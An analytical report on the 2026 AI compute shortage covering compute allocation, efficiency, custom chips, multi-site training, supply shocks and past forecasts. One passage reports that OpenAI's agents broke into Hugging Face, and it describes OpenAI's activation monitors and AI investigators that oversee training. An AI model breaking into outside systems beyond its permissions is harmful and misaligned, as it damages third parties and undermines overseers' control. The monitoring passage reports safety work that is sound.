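Suppose a developer plans to use 100 units of compute, with 50 for customers, 45 for experiments and 5 for final training runs, which are roughly OpenAI's proportions. If only 90 units arrive, cancelling every final run would cover half of the shortfall. Taking all 10 units from experiments instead would cut experiments by 22%, and taking them from customers would cut service by 20%. Anthropic cut service in spring 2026 by placing limits on its subscribers. Ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental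 work to ChatGPT (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*).

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers during training, which is the same work as serving customers. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said the company's models are now in near-constant training.

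AI agents that help with research are a fast-growing use of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Epoch AI found that this usage was doubling roughly every month.

Safety monitoring needs chips as well. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Its share of all OpenAI's compute is much smaller. If the monitored work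 used 30% of the company's chips, monitoring would need another 6%.

OpenAI's safety restrictions also showed how easily compute moves between uses. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, and OpenAI's percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had plenty of other work waiting, as you would expect in a company short of chips.

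### Smaller and cheaper models

For each token, a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter to serve and six to train. A developer with many users can save compute by training a smaller model on more tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 10 trillion tokens of training, and one with 50 billion can match it after 30 trillion. Training the smaller model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 6 × 10²⁴, but each token it processes afterwards takes 100 billion fewer. The smaller model makes up the difference after processing 30 trillion tokens, which would take about seven hours at the 1.2 billion tokens a second that Google reported.

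Developers also cut costs by distilling large models into small ones, storing numbers with fewer bits and improving the software that runs the chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is much faster than the average. The rate varies widely between tests, and an earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

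Costs were falling quickly before the shortages of 2026, and competition would have kept pushing them down anyway. Scarcity adds to the incentive to improve efficiency, because a developer that can't buy more chips can only serve more people by using less compute for each.

Models that are cheaper to run ease every shortage, since each task needs less silicon, memory and electricity. But people respond by using more AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), discounts and lower prices on new models cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or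 47%.

The savings are also largest for abilities that are no longer new. Customers who want the best available model pay for a larger or slower one, which takes correspondingly more chips to run.

### Developers' own chips

A company that designs its own chip can leave out features it doesn't need and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google has the largest programme and shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's Trainium2 chips in Indiana provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about two fifths of Anthropic's total.

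OpenAI now has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reports that Jalapeño produced more tokens per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with on the InferenceX benchmark. The test used GPT-OSS 120B, a far smaller model than OpenAI's best. If the result holds for larger models, Jalapeño would help at sites short of power.

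Google has used its own chips since 2015 and Amazon announced Trainium in 2020, so both programmes predate the shortages. But the shortages have probably brought both companies more outside customers. Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud had reached about $121.3 billion by November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Custom chips do little to ease the shortage of parts, because they use the same high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's chips and mostly the same TSMC wafers and packaging. Google's TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes of memory, about as much as Nvidia's GB200, and slightly less computing power (2.3 H100 equivalents against 2.5). If memory is the binding constraint, each TPUv7 uses memory that could have gone into about one GB200, so the world gains no computing power, though Google gains control over who uses the chip.

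A custom chip adds to world supply if it does more work with each gigabyte of memory, or if it is made on production lines that would otherwise be idle. The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks to have Samsung manufacture a chip. Using Samsung's logic factories would reduce demand on TSMC's somewhat, though the chip would still need memory. Custom chips would also help if money were the tightest constraint, as Broadcom's chief executive said in October, because the same budget would buy more of them.

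### Renting from rivals

In May 2026, an agreement with SpaceX gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had the compute of about 300,000 H100s, which was half of what SpaceX's AI division had at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic had then. Building that much new capacity would normally have taken Anthropic more than a year.

Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 was $1.25 billion a month. For Colossus 1 alone, that would have been about $5.70 an hour for each H100e, more than twice the usual H100 rent that March. The share of Colossus 2 made the actual hourly price lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still have paid a large premium.

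SpaceX had its own reasons for renting out the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (IT之家, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors the agreement let it earn money from unused capacity. Renting out the chips added to the world's working supply only to the extent that they had been idle.

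Anthropic rented computing capacity from SpaceX, a competitor, because it didn't have enough, which is probably also why it accepted such a short contract. In May, Musk described the agreement as a 180-day lease that either side could end with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since expanded the agreement, and neither can give notice before January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Anthropic could therefore lose some of this capacity by April 2027.

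Short-term compute contracts are also expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending, and blamed it for much of that quarter's $567 million operating loss. Anthropic says in its prospectus that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, and it plans to replace it with its own dedicated infrastructure.

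Renting out chips can also change what their owner builds. SpaceX now earns more than half of its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Musk has pushed aside internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. When rents are high, SpaceX gives up more income for each chip it keeps for its own research. High rents could therefore leave fewer companies trying to build the best models.

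### Training across several sites

Training one model at several sites lets a developer combine chips that no single grid connection could power. Each site usually holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. In every training step, each site computes a gradient, which has one number for each parameter showing how it should change. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

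For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 2 bytes per number, a gradient takes up 2 terabytes. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds of computation and the link between two sites carries 1 terabit a second. Sending the gradient would take 16 seconds, so the chips would be idle more than 60% of the time unless they could compute and communicate at once. A link ten times as fast would cut the transfer to 1.6 seconds.

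Distance matters less than bandwidth in this arrangement. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, a tiny delay in a 10-second step. That delay would be far too long if the developer split a single copy of the model between the sites, because the chips would have to exchange data many times within each step. If the sites have different chips, the faster site has to wait for the slower one after every step unless the developer gives the faster site more of the work.

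Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronising less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps. The sites then exchange only the total change in each parameter since the last synchronisation, average them and continue from the same updated model. In the example above, the 16-second transfer would happen once every 5,000 seconds and waste about 0.3% of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. In DeepMind's first tests, there was no loss of quality with eight groups of chips, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

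Google has used the ordinary method, with an exchange at every step, on much larger models. In 2023 it said it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, which its own fast network made possible. Epoch AI puts that run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one nineteenth of its estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres but didn't disclose the size of the run, so the largest run of this kind was probably bigger than Gemini Ultra's.

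Groups that train over the ordinary internet are much further behind. One of the largest models trained this way, Covenant-72B, appeared in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual approximation puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra's. Its developers showed that volunteers can train a sizeable model together, but such groups are nowhere near replacing a gigawatt campus.

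Scarce power gives developers a strong reason to link sites, especially if the largest single campuses stop growing for much of 2027. Linking eases local power shortages by letting a developer use several smaller grid connections. Some developers would have linked sites anyway because their training runs outgrew one building. Linking doesn't add chips, and it requires more of the optical components that Broadcom says are scarce.

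Most work doesn't need such links. Experiments are separate runs, so a developer can put each one at a different site. In reinforcement learning, distant sites can generate answers and send them back as text, and they need a new copy of the model only occasionally. A lack of giant campuses therefore limits final pre-training runs more than anything else a developer does.

### Building where there is power

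Developers can build data centers near distant power supplies because the output is easy to transmit. A rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 150 kilowatts and, by Epoch AI's corrected estimate, can generate 400,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 1.6 megabytes of text a second, which a home broadband connection could carry. Users' inputs bring the total to about 14 megabytes a second. A user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice the extra milliseconds from a distant site.

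Of the five responses, relocation is the one shortages have most clearly caused. Data centres had long clustered in northern Virginia because of its network connections, and developers would have less reason to leave if the local utility could supply them. New customers there faced waits of up to seven years, while OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, went from no working chips to 824 MW in about 17 months, which shows how much a developer can gain by building elsewhere. Cheap land and tax breaks also draw developers away.

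Developers who move to a region with spare power make better use of existing plants and lines, but planned projects can soon exceed the spare capacity, as they have in Texas. Developers then need new power plants wherever they go. Better Data Center Project reports that companies are building 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants to supply the US grid, largely because of data centres, in addition to the gas plants planned at data-centre sites.

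Most of this movement has stayed within the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up there, according to customs records analysed by Epoch AI. Besides electricity, developers consider financing, security and export rules. Chips are scarcer than power in late 2026, so a site with plenty of electricity helps only a developer that can get chips to fill it.

### Who loses when large buyers reserve supply

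Suppliers favour customers who can promise to buy for years. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion in early November, according to Rijo. Buyers that can't make such promises must compete for the remaining supply, often at the higher short-term prices that Anthropic complained about.

Universities are in a weak position because their grants are small and fixed. A grant of $100,000 would have paid for about 59,000 hours on an H100 at October 2025 prices, but only 43,000 hours at March 2026 prices. The 2026 shortage made an existing problem worse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power it tracked had already risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, leaving universities and governments with about a fifth. Much of that change reflects how fast companies were spending.

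Start-ups with rich investors can still get chips, but they must make large commitments. Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month until 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). That is $1.8 billion a year, nearly 13 times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. A start-up that signs such a contract and then loses customers still has to pay, and some have already rented more than they need. Start-ups without that money can copy the leaders' methods, but in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A new training run takes about three months, during which the leaders move further ahead.

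Shortages do the most harm to small groups that want to train large models themselves, including researchers who want to check the leading developers' results independently. Start-ups that only use AI are better off, because they benefit from falling prices without training anything. So are academics who study how models behave or use them as tools.

Countries outside America and China have nearly four fifths of the world's people but have received only about 18% of new AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI. China has received about 10%, including chips made there. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who uses them. People in a country with no data centres can still pay for AI over the internet, but they depend on foreign companies that may ration their service when demand is high. The American rule of November, though aimed mainly at China, also makes it harder for buyers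 in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries to import advanced chips.

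## What could stop the growth of computing power outright?

Only a war or blockade that shut down Taiwan's chip factories seems able to stop the supply of new AI chips before 2028, and even then the chips already in data centres would keep running. In 2026 the world lost nearly a third of its helium supply, with no visible effect on chip production in Taiwan or South Korea. If investors stopped financing data centres, growth would slow, but the largest cloud companies could still buy chips with their own income.

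| Shock | What cushions it | When it would bite | Likely effect by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan, or a blockade | Chips that have already left the island | Within weeks or months | Almost no new AI chips |
| Large earthquake in Taiwan | Factories elsewhere on the island | At once | Weeks or months of lost output at some factories |
| Helium cut | Stocks, recycling, American supply | After months | Little, judging by 2026 |
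| Chinese ban on rare earths | Stocks held by chipmakers and toolmakers | After months | Slower expansion of factories |
| Withdrawal of finance | Cloud companies' income, signed contracts | Over several quarters | Slower growth |

### The helium shock of 2026

Chipmakers use helium during etching and to cool EUV lithography machines (Zafar, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, 2026). They have no affordable substitute. A physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

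Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, during its war with Israel and the US. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari plants, and heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* reports that repairs to the helium plant could take years. To protect their own supplies, Russia then restricted exports in April and China announced a temporary export ban on July 10, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026).

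Taiwan and South Korea were badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korean chipmakers got about 65% of their helium from Qatar, according to Technical Review Middle East. Large stockpiles are impractical because helium escapes from its containers at about 1% a day, so a full tank loses a quarter of its contents in a month and 60% in three months. TSMC still usually keeps several months' supply, and it recycles some of what it uses.

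Opinions differed about how much damage this would do. In mid-March, Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) reported growing worry among investors and executives, despite reassurances from TSMC and Taiwanese officials. Two weeks later, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026) predicted that chip sales would barely suffer, because the industry's supply-chain managers had always reacted quickly.

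Hutcheson has been right so far. By July the US, the world's largest helium producer, had become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). TSMC's revenue rose 16% between the second and third quarters to $46.7 billion, which 张 notes was above the top of the company's forecast. Its quarterly profit was a record (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*).

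South Korea's chip exports reached a record $62.98 billion in November, 3.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Higher prices account for part of the increase. Chip exports rose 4% between September and November, while the contract price of a common memory chip rose 6%, according to figures in 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. South Korean factories may therefore have shipped no more memory in November than in September, but there is no sign of a collapse.

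Helium did become harder to get. One of the three helium suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, restricted its deliveries. But a chemist whom Marketplace interviewed in November hadn't heard of any plant closing, and SK Hynix had said early in the year that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. If the shortage worsened, AI chips would probably be among the last products affected. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics, quoted by 3DTested, expected chipmakers to save scarce helium for AI chips because those earn the highest margins.

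A second large loss of helium supply would be more dangerous because the world has already used up its easiest alternative. The US finished selling its national helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 it added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

### Chinese limits on rare earths

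China has little power over the supply of helium, because it imports most of what it uses, but it has more over rare earths, since it refines about 90% of the world's supply. These metals go into the magnets and lasers inside chipmaking machines and the powders that polish wafers. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, with extra scrutiny for advanced chips. Weeks later it suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with the US.

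That suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the shortages that TSMC's chief executive and Broadcom described in early December didn't include rare earths. A full ban would probably hurt the toolmakers first. TSMC could keep its existing machines running until it ran out of spare parts or polishing powder, but new machines would arrive even later than they do now. A ban that lasted only a few months would therefore affect chip output mostly after 2027.

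### War, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan

Taiwan coped with the helium shortage because ships from other countries could still reach it. A blockade would cut off gas, chemicals and spare parts together, and could stop finished chips from leaving.

Electricity might run short first. Taiwan generates much of its power from imported natural gas and has only 11 days of it in reserve, according to 3DTested. When the war in the Gulf disrupted deliveries in March, Taiwan was able to buy replacement cargoes, probably at a high price. Under a blockade, it would have to ration power. The government would have good reason to supply the chip factories first, but a sudden outage can ruin wafers that have spent months in production. In a war, the factories could also be damaged or lose the foreign engineers who maintain their machines.

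No other country could make up for the loss of TSMC's factories in Taiwan by the end of 2027. The company's expansion will keep most production on the island, because it plans 13 new advanced plants there over the next few years and only five or six abroad. Huawei could go on making chips in China, but its 2026 output is less than 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide that year.

The loss would affect data centres after a delay, because operators would still have new chips to install for weeks or months after exports stopped.

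The published probabilities are low but not negligible. As of late October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a full-scale invasion a 12% chance before 2028 (casens, 2022). In November 2025, forecasters on a companion question gave a full blockade a 40% chance before 2030. If the risk is the same every month, these figures imply about a 6% chance of an invasion and a 12% chance of a blockade between now and the end of 2027. The two risks overlap, since an invasion would probably involve a blockade.

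Experts have since sounded less worried. US intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China was not preparing an invasion or full blockade in 2027. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* collects similar views. The Economist Intelligence Unit said in May that an invasion was unlikely, and the analyst Amanda Hsiao argued that purges of China's top generals had ruled one out for at least two years. These judgements are mainly about an invasion, so they are less reassuring about a blockade.

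A blockade would also badly damage China's economy. Vision of Humanity cites an estimate that it would shrink China's economy by 7% in the first year, Taiwan's by nearly 40% and the world's by 2.8%. A 2022 report commissioned by the American chip industry, cited by Finviz, put the possible losses at 16% for China and 11% for the US. The two estimates for China differ widely because they depend heavily on assumptions about trade and the length of the crisis.

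Earthquakes are far more common in Taiwan than blockades but do less lasting harm. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake in 1999 cut power to the chip factories in Hsinchu, and most were working again within weeks. In January 2025 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. TSMC scrapped some wafers and estimated its loss at about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), less than 1% of that quarter's revenue. A much stronger earthquake close to Tainan could cut off a large part of the world's AI chip supply for months, because replacement machines are scarce, though factories in Hsinchu, Taichung and Kaohsiung would probably survive.

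### Could investors end the boom?

Until 2026, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the operating cash flow and capital spending in official filings from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, covering the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at other dates put the crossover between the second and fourth quarters.

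*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and brought in $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Spending exceeded cash flow for the first time in records going back to 2011, about when Epoch AI expected. The table compares each company's third-quarter free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, with the date when Epoch AI's trends showed its spending exceeding its cash flow. The quarterly figures come from 张.

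| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet and Meta reached that point early, though a single quarter can mislead. Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of chips to sell, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that over the past 12 months the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

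The five companies will need far more outside money in 2027. If the nine-month pace continues for the rest of 2026 and both of Epoch AI's trends then hold for another year, they would spend about $1.26 trillion in 2027 and bring in about $890 billion. Investors would have to supply the other $370 billion. The credit-rating agency S&P expects large cloud companies' free cash flow to stay negative in 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

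Shareholders are becoming less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on October 29, after its results, and Meta's fell by 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the boom now depends on capital markets' willingness to fund it. But lenders are still willing to lend. On the day Alphabet's shares fell, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. None of the companies has said it is pulling back. Microsoft did lower its spending forecast by $5 billion, but this was because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

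AI developers have less income than the cloud companies and need more help borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a plan it announced when its annual revenue was running at less than $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, must cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, for which Google offers similar support.

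Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected portion. The partners hope to finance more than 20 GW by 2028 through similar deals. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute.

The case study shows that investors will lend tens of billions of dollars to a fast-growing company, but it is weaker evidence that they will lend hundreds of billions. At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would cost up to $700 billion. Broadcom's and Google's guarantees would also be worth least in a general slump in AI demand, when several customers might default together.

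Some in the industry, including Broadcom's chief executive, already see capital as the main limit. The Information takes the same view in an article based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies rely heavily on borrowed money, so they could run out of funding while Microsoft and Google were still buying.

If outside finance disappeared completely on January 1, 2027, the five largest companies could still spend $890 billion of their own money, about 20% more than in 2026. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so that money would buy roughly 1.6 times as much compute as in 2026. If the rest of the industry followed the same path, the world's stock of computing power would still nearly double in 2027. It would grow less if the companies' other businesses also suffered, or if the companies kept back cash for dividends. Existing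 contracts would also slow any cuts in spending. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases.

### Losing half of 2027's deliveries

If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will rise from about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 137 million at the end of 2027. If half of the chips due in 2027 never arrive, the total will still reach about 95 million.

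The timing of a shock matters because sales grow during the year. If they rise steadily, the second half of 2027 will account for 61% of that year's deliveries.

| What happens in 2027 | H100e delivered | Total at the end of 2027 | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6-fold |
| Deliveries stop on October 1 | 55 million | 108 million | 2-fold |
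| Half of the year's deliveries are lost | 42 million | 95 million | 1.8-fold |
| Deliveries stop on July 1 | 32 million | 86 million | 1.6-fold |
| Deliveries stop on January 1 | None | 53 million | None |

Even in the last row, the number of working chips would keep rising for a while. If installation takes three months, about 11 million of the 53 million H100e won't yet be running on January 1. Operators could install them over the following months, which would increase the computing power in operation by more than a quarter.

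The existing chips would keep running because they need electricity, cooling and maintenance, but no helium or new wafers. More than 60% of the stock at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old. If 5% of the chips failed in a year without being replaced, a stock of 53 million H100e would lose fewer than 3 million.

A financial crash wouldn't give owners much reason to switch chips off either. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September, while the electricity to run and cool it costs about 15 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A bankrupt cloud company's creditors would earn more by renting out its chips, or selling them to someone who would, than by leaving them idle.

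### Progress without new chips

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slows, because companies can research and train new models with the chips they already have. Developers would keep finding better training methods and cheaper ways to run models. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, these improvements would continue even if the compute used for experiments stayed fixed, but they would come more and more slowly.

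If deliveries stopped, the leading developers could also keep growing for a year or more by taking chips from the rest of the industry, which probably had more than half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Rents would rise, and the developers with the most revenue could outbid smaller companies.

Today's hardware could support much larger training runs. At a third of their peak speed, the nearly 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A 180-day run would double that. Developers normally avoid such long runs because better chips and methods arrive before the run ends. If no new chips were coming, they would lose less by starting early and training for longer.

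Each of these choices takes chips away from something else. A developer that reserved a gigawatt campus for six months of training would probably have to raise its prices or tighten its usage limits.

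## How far can projections for 2026 and 2027 be trusted?

Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 got the amount of AI computing power roughly right, and their errors were usually underestimates. They were less reliable about which input would run short and how quickly more compute would lead to more capable AI. If the trend in chip sales continues, about 137 million H100e will have been sold by the end of 2027. Anything from 100 to 155 million would be unsurprising, and tens of millions of the H100e sold wouldn't be running yet.

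### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: power, chips, training data and latency (the delays that build up when each step of a calculation has to wait for the one before). For each, it estimated the supply in 2030, how much one developer could get, and the largest run this would allow.

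| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, with several sites linked | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, then chips.

The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing up to 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

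27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW, of which 30 GW would go to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, enough for the run.

Training runs have followed this path so far. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, gives about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶. The match is partly luck, because the record rises in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was three times the trend, and the record less than doubled over the next 14 months.

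The study's main error was underestimating how fast AI data centres could get power. Its figures imply that AI capacity would grow by 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW two years later. The true figure was probably 10–13 GW, based on 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt and the United States having 72% of the world's AI compute. The study also projected single campuses of 1–5 GW by 2030, and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW in 2026. One of its examples was Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which two utilities were trying to cap at 300 MW. Companies still built gigawatt campuses at other sites, often using gas turbines.

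In late 2026 chips seem scarcer than power, although Epoch AI predicted the opposite. Power could become the scarcer of the two before 2030. The forecast for 2030 also depends on how long developers are willing to let training runs last. If runs still last 72 days, as Llama 3.1's did, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 GW, twice what Epoch AI thought one company could obtain.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

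In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its figures for computing power came from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

The growth rate is the product of two others. Dean extended Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency, in which a given area of silicon does 1.35 times as much work each year. He then estimated that factories would make 1.65 times as much AI silicon each year. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory lines would double their raw output, but newer designs are harder to make, which would offset part of the gain.

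The right-hand column of this table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates, and its 2026 figures assume that sales grow 2.5-fold this year.

| | Dean's figure | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 million | 13.3 million |
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Sold in 2026 | 25 million | 33 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million |

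Dean's total for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, because two errors partly cancelled out. His starting figure was higher than Epoch AI's, and he expected the stock to double in 2025, but it tripled. Some of the difference between the starting figures may come from old chips, because Epoch AI's records only go back to 2022 for Nvidia and to 2023 or 2024 for other designers. By the end of 2026 the errors no longer cancel out, and the forecast looks about 25% too low.

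Dean also thought a shortage of wafers was "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips within three years. He estimated that AI used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023 and assumed this share might double every year, which gives 12% in 2025, the same as Epoch AI's later estimate. But he missed the wafer shortage of 2026, because combining 5 nm and 3 nm output obscured how crowded the 3 nm lines would become, and because he left out the new demand for CPUs.

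AI spending also appears to be about a year ahead of Dean's forecast. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

### What the 75% score measures

The AI Futures Project has twice graded *AI 2027* by the pace of real events relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion that October. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June, so the rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

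The first grading, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), covered 15 numerical predictions and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of those were on pace. To keep compute from dominating the result, the graders averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, and their median was 84%.

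They were least sure about the largest training run. Their best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Outsiders can be unsure how large a training run was even after it has finished.

The second grading, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), came out in August and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Using 75%, it projected that AI could replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028.

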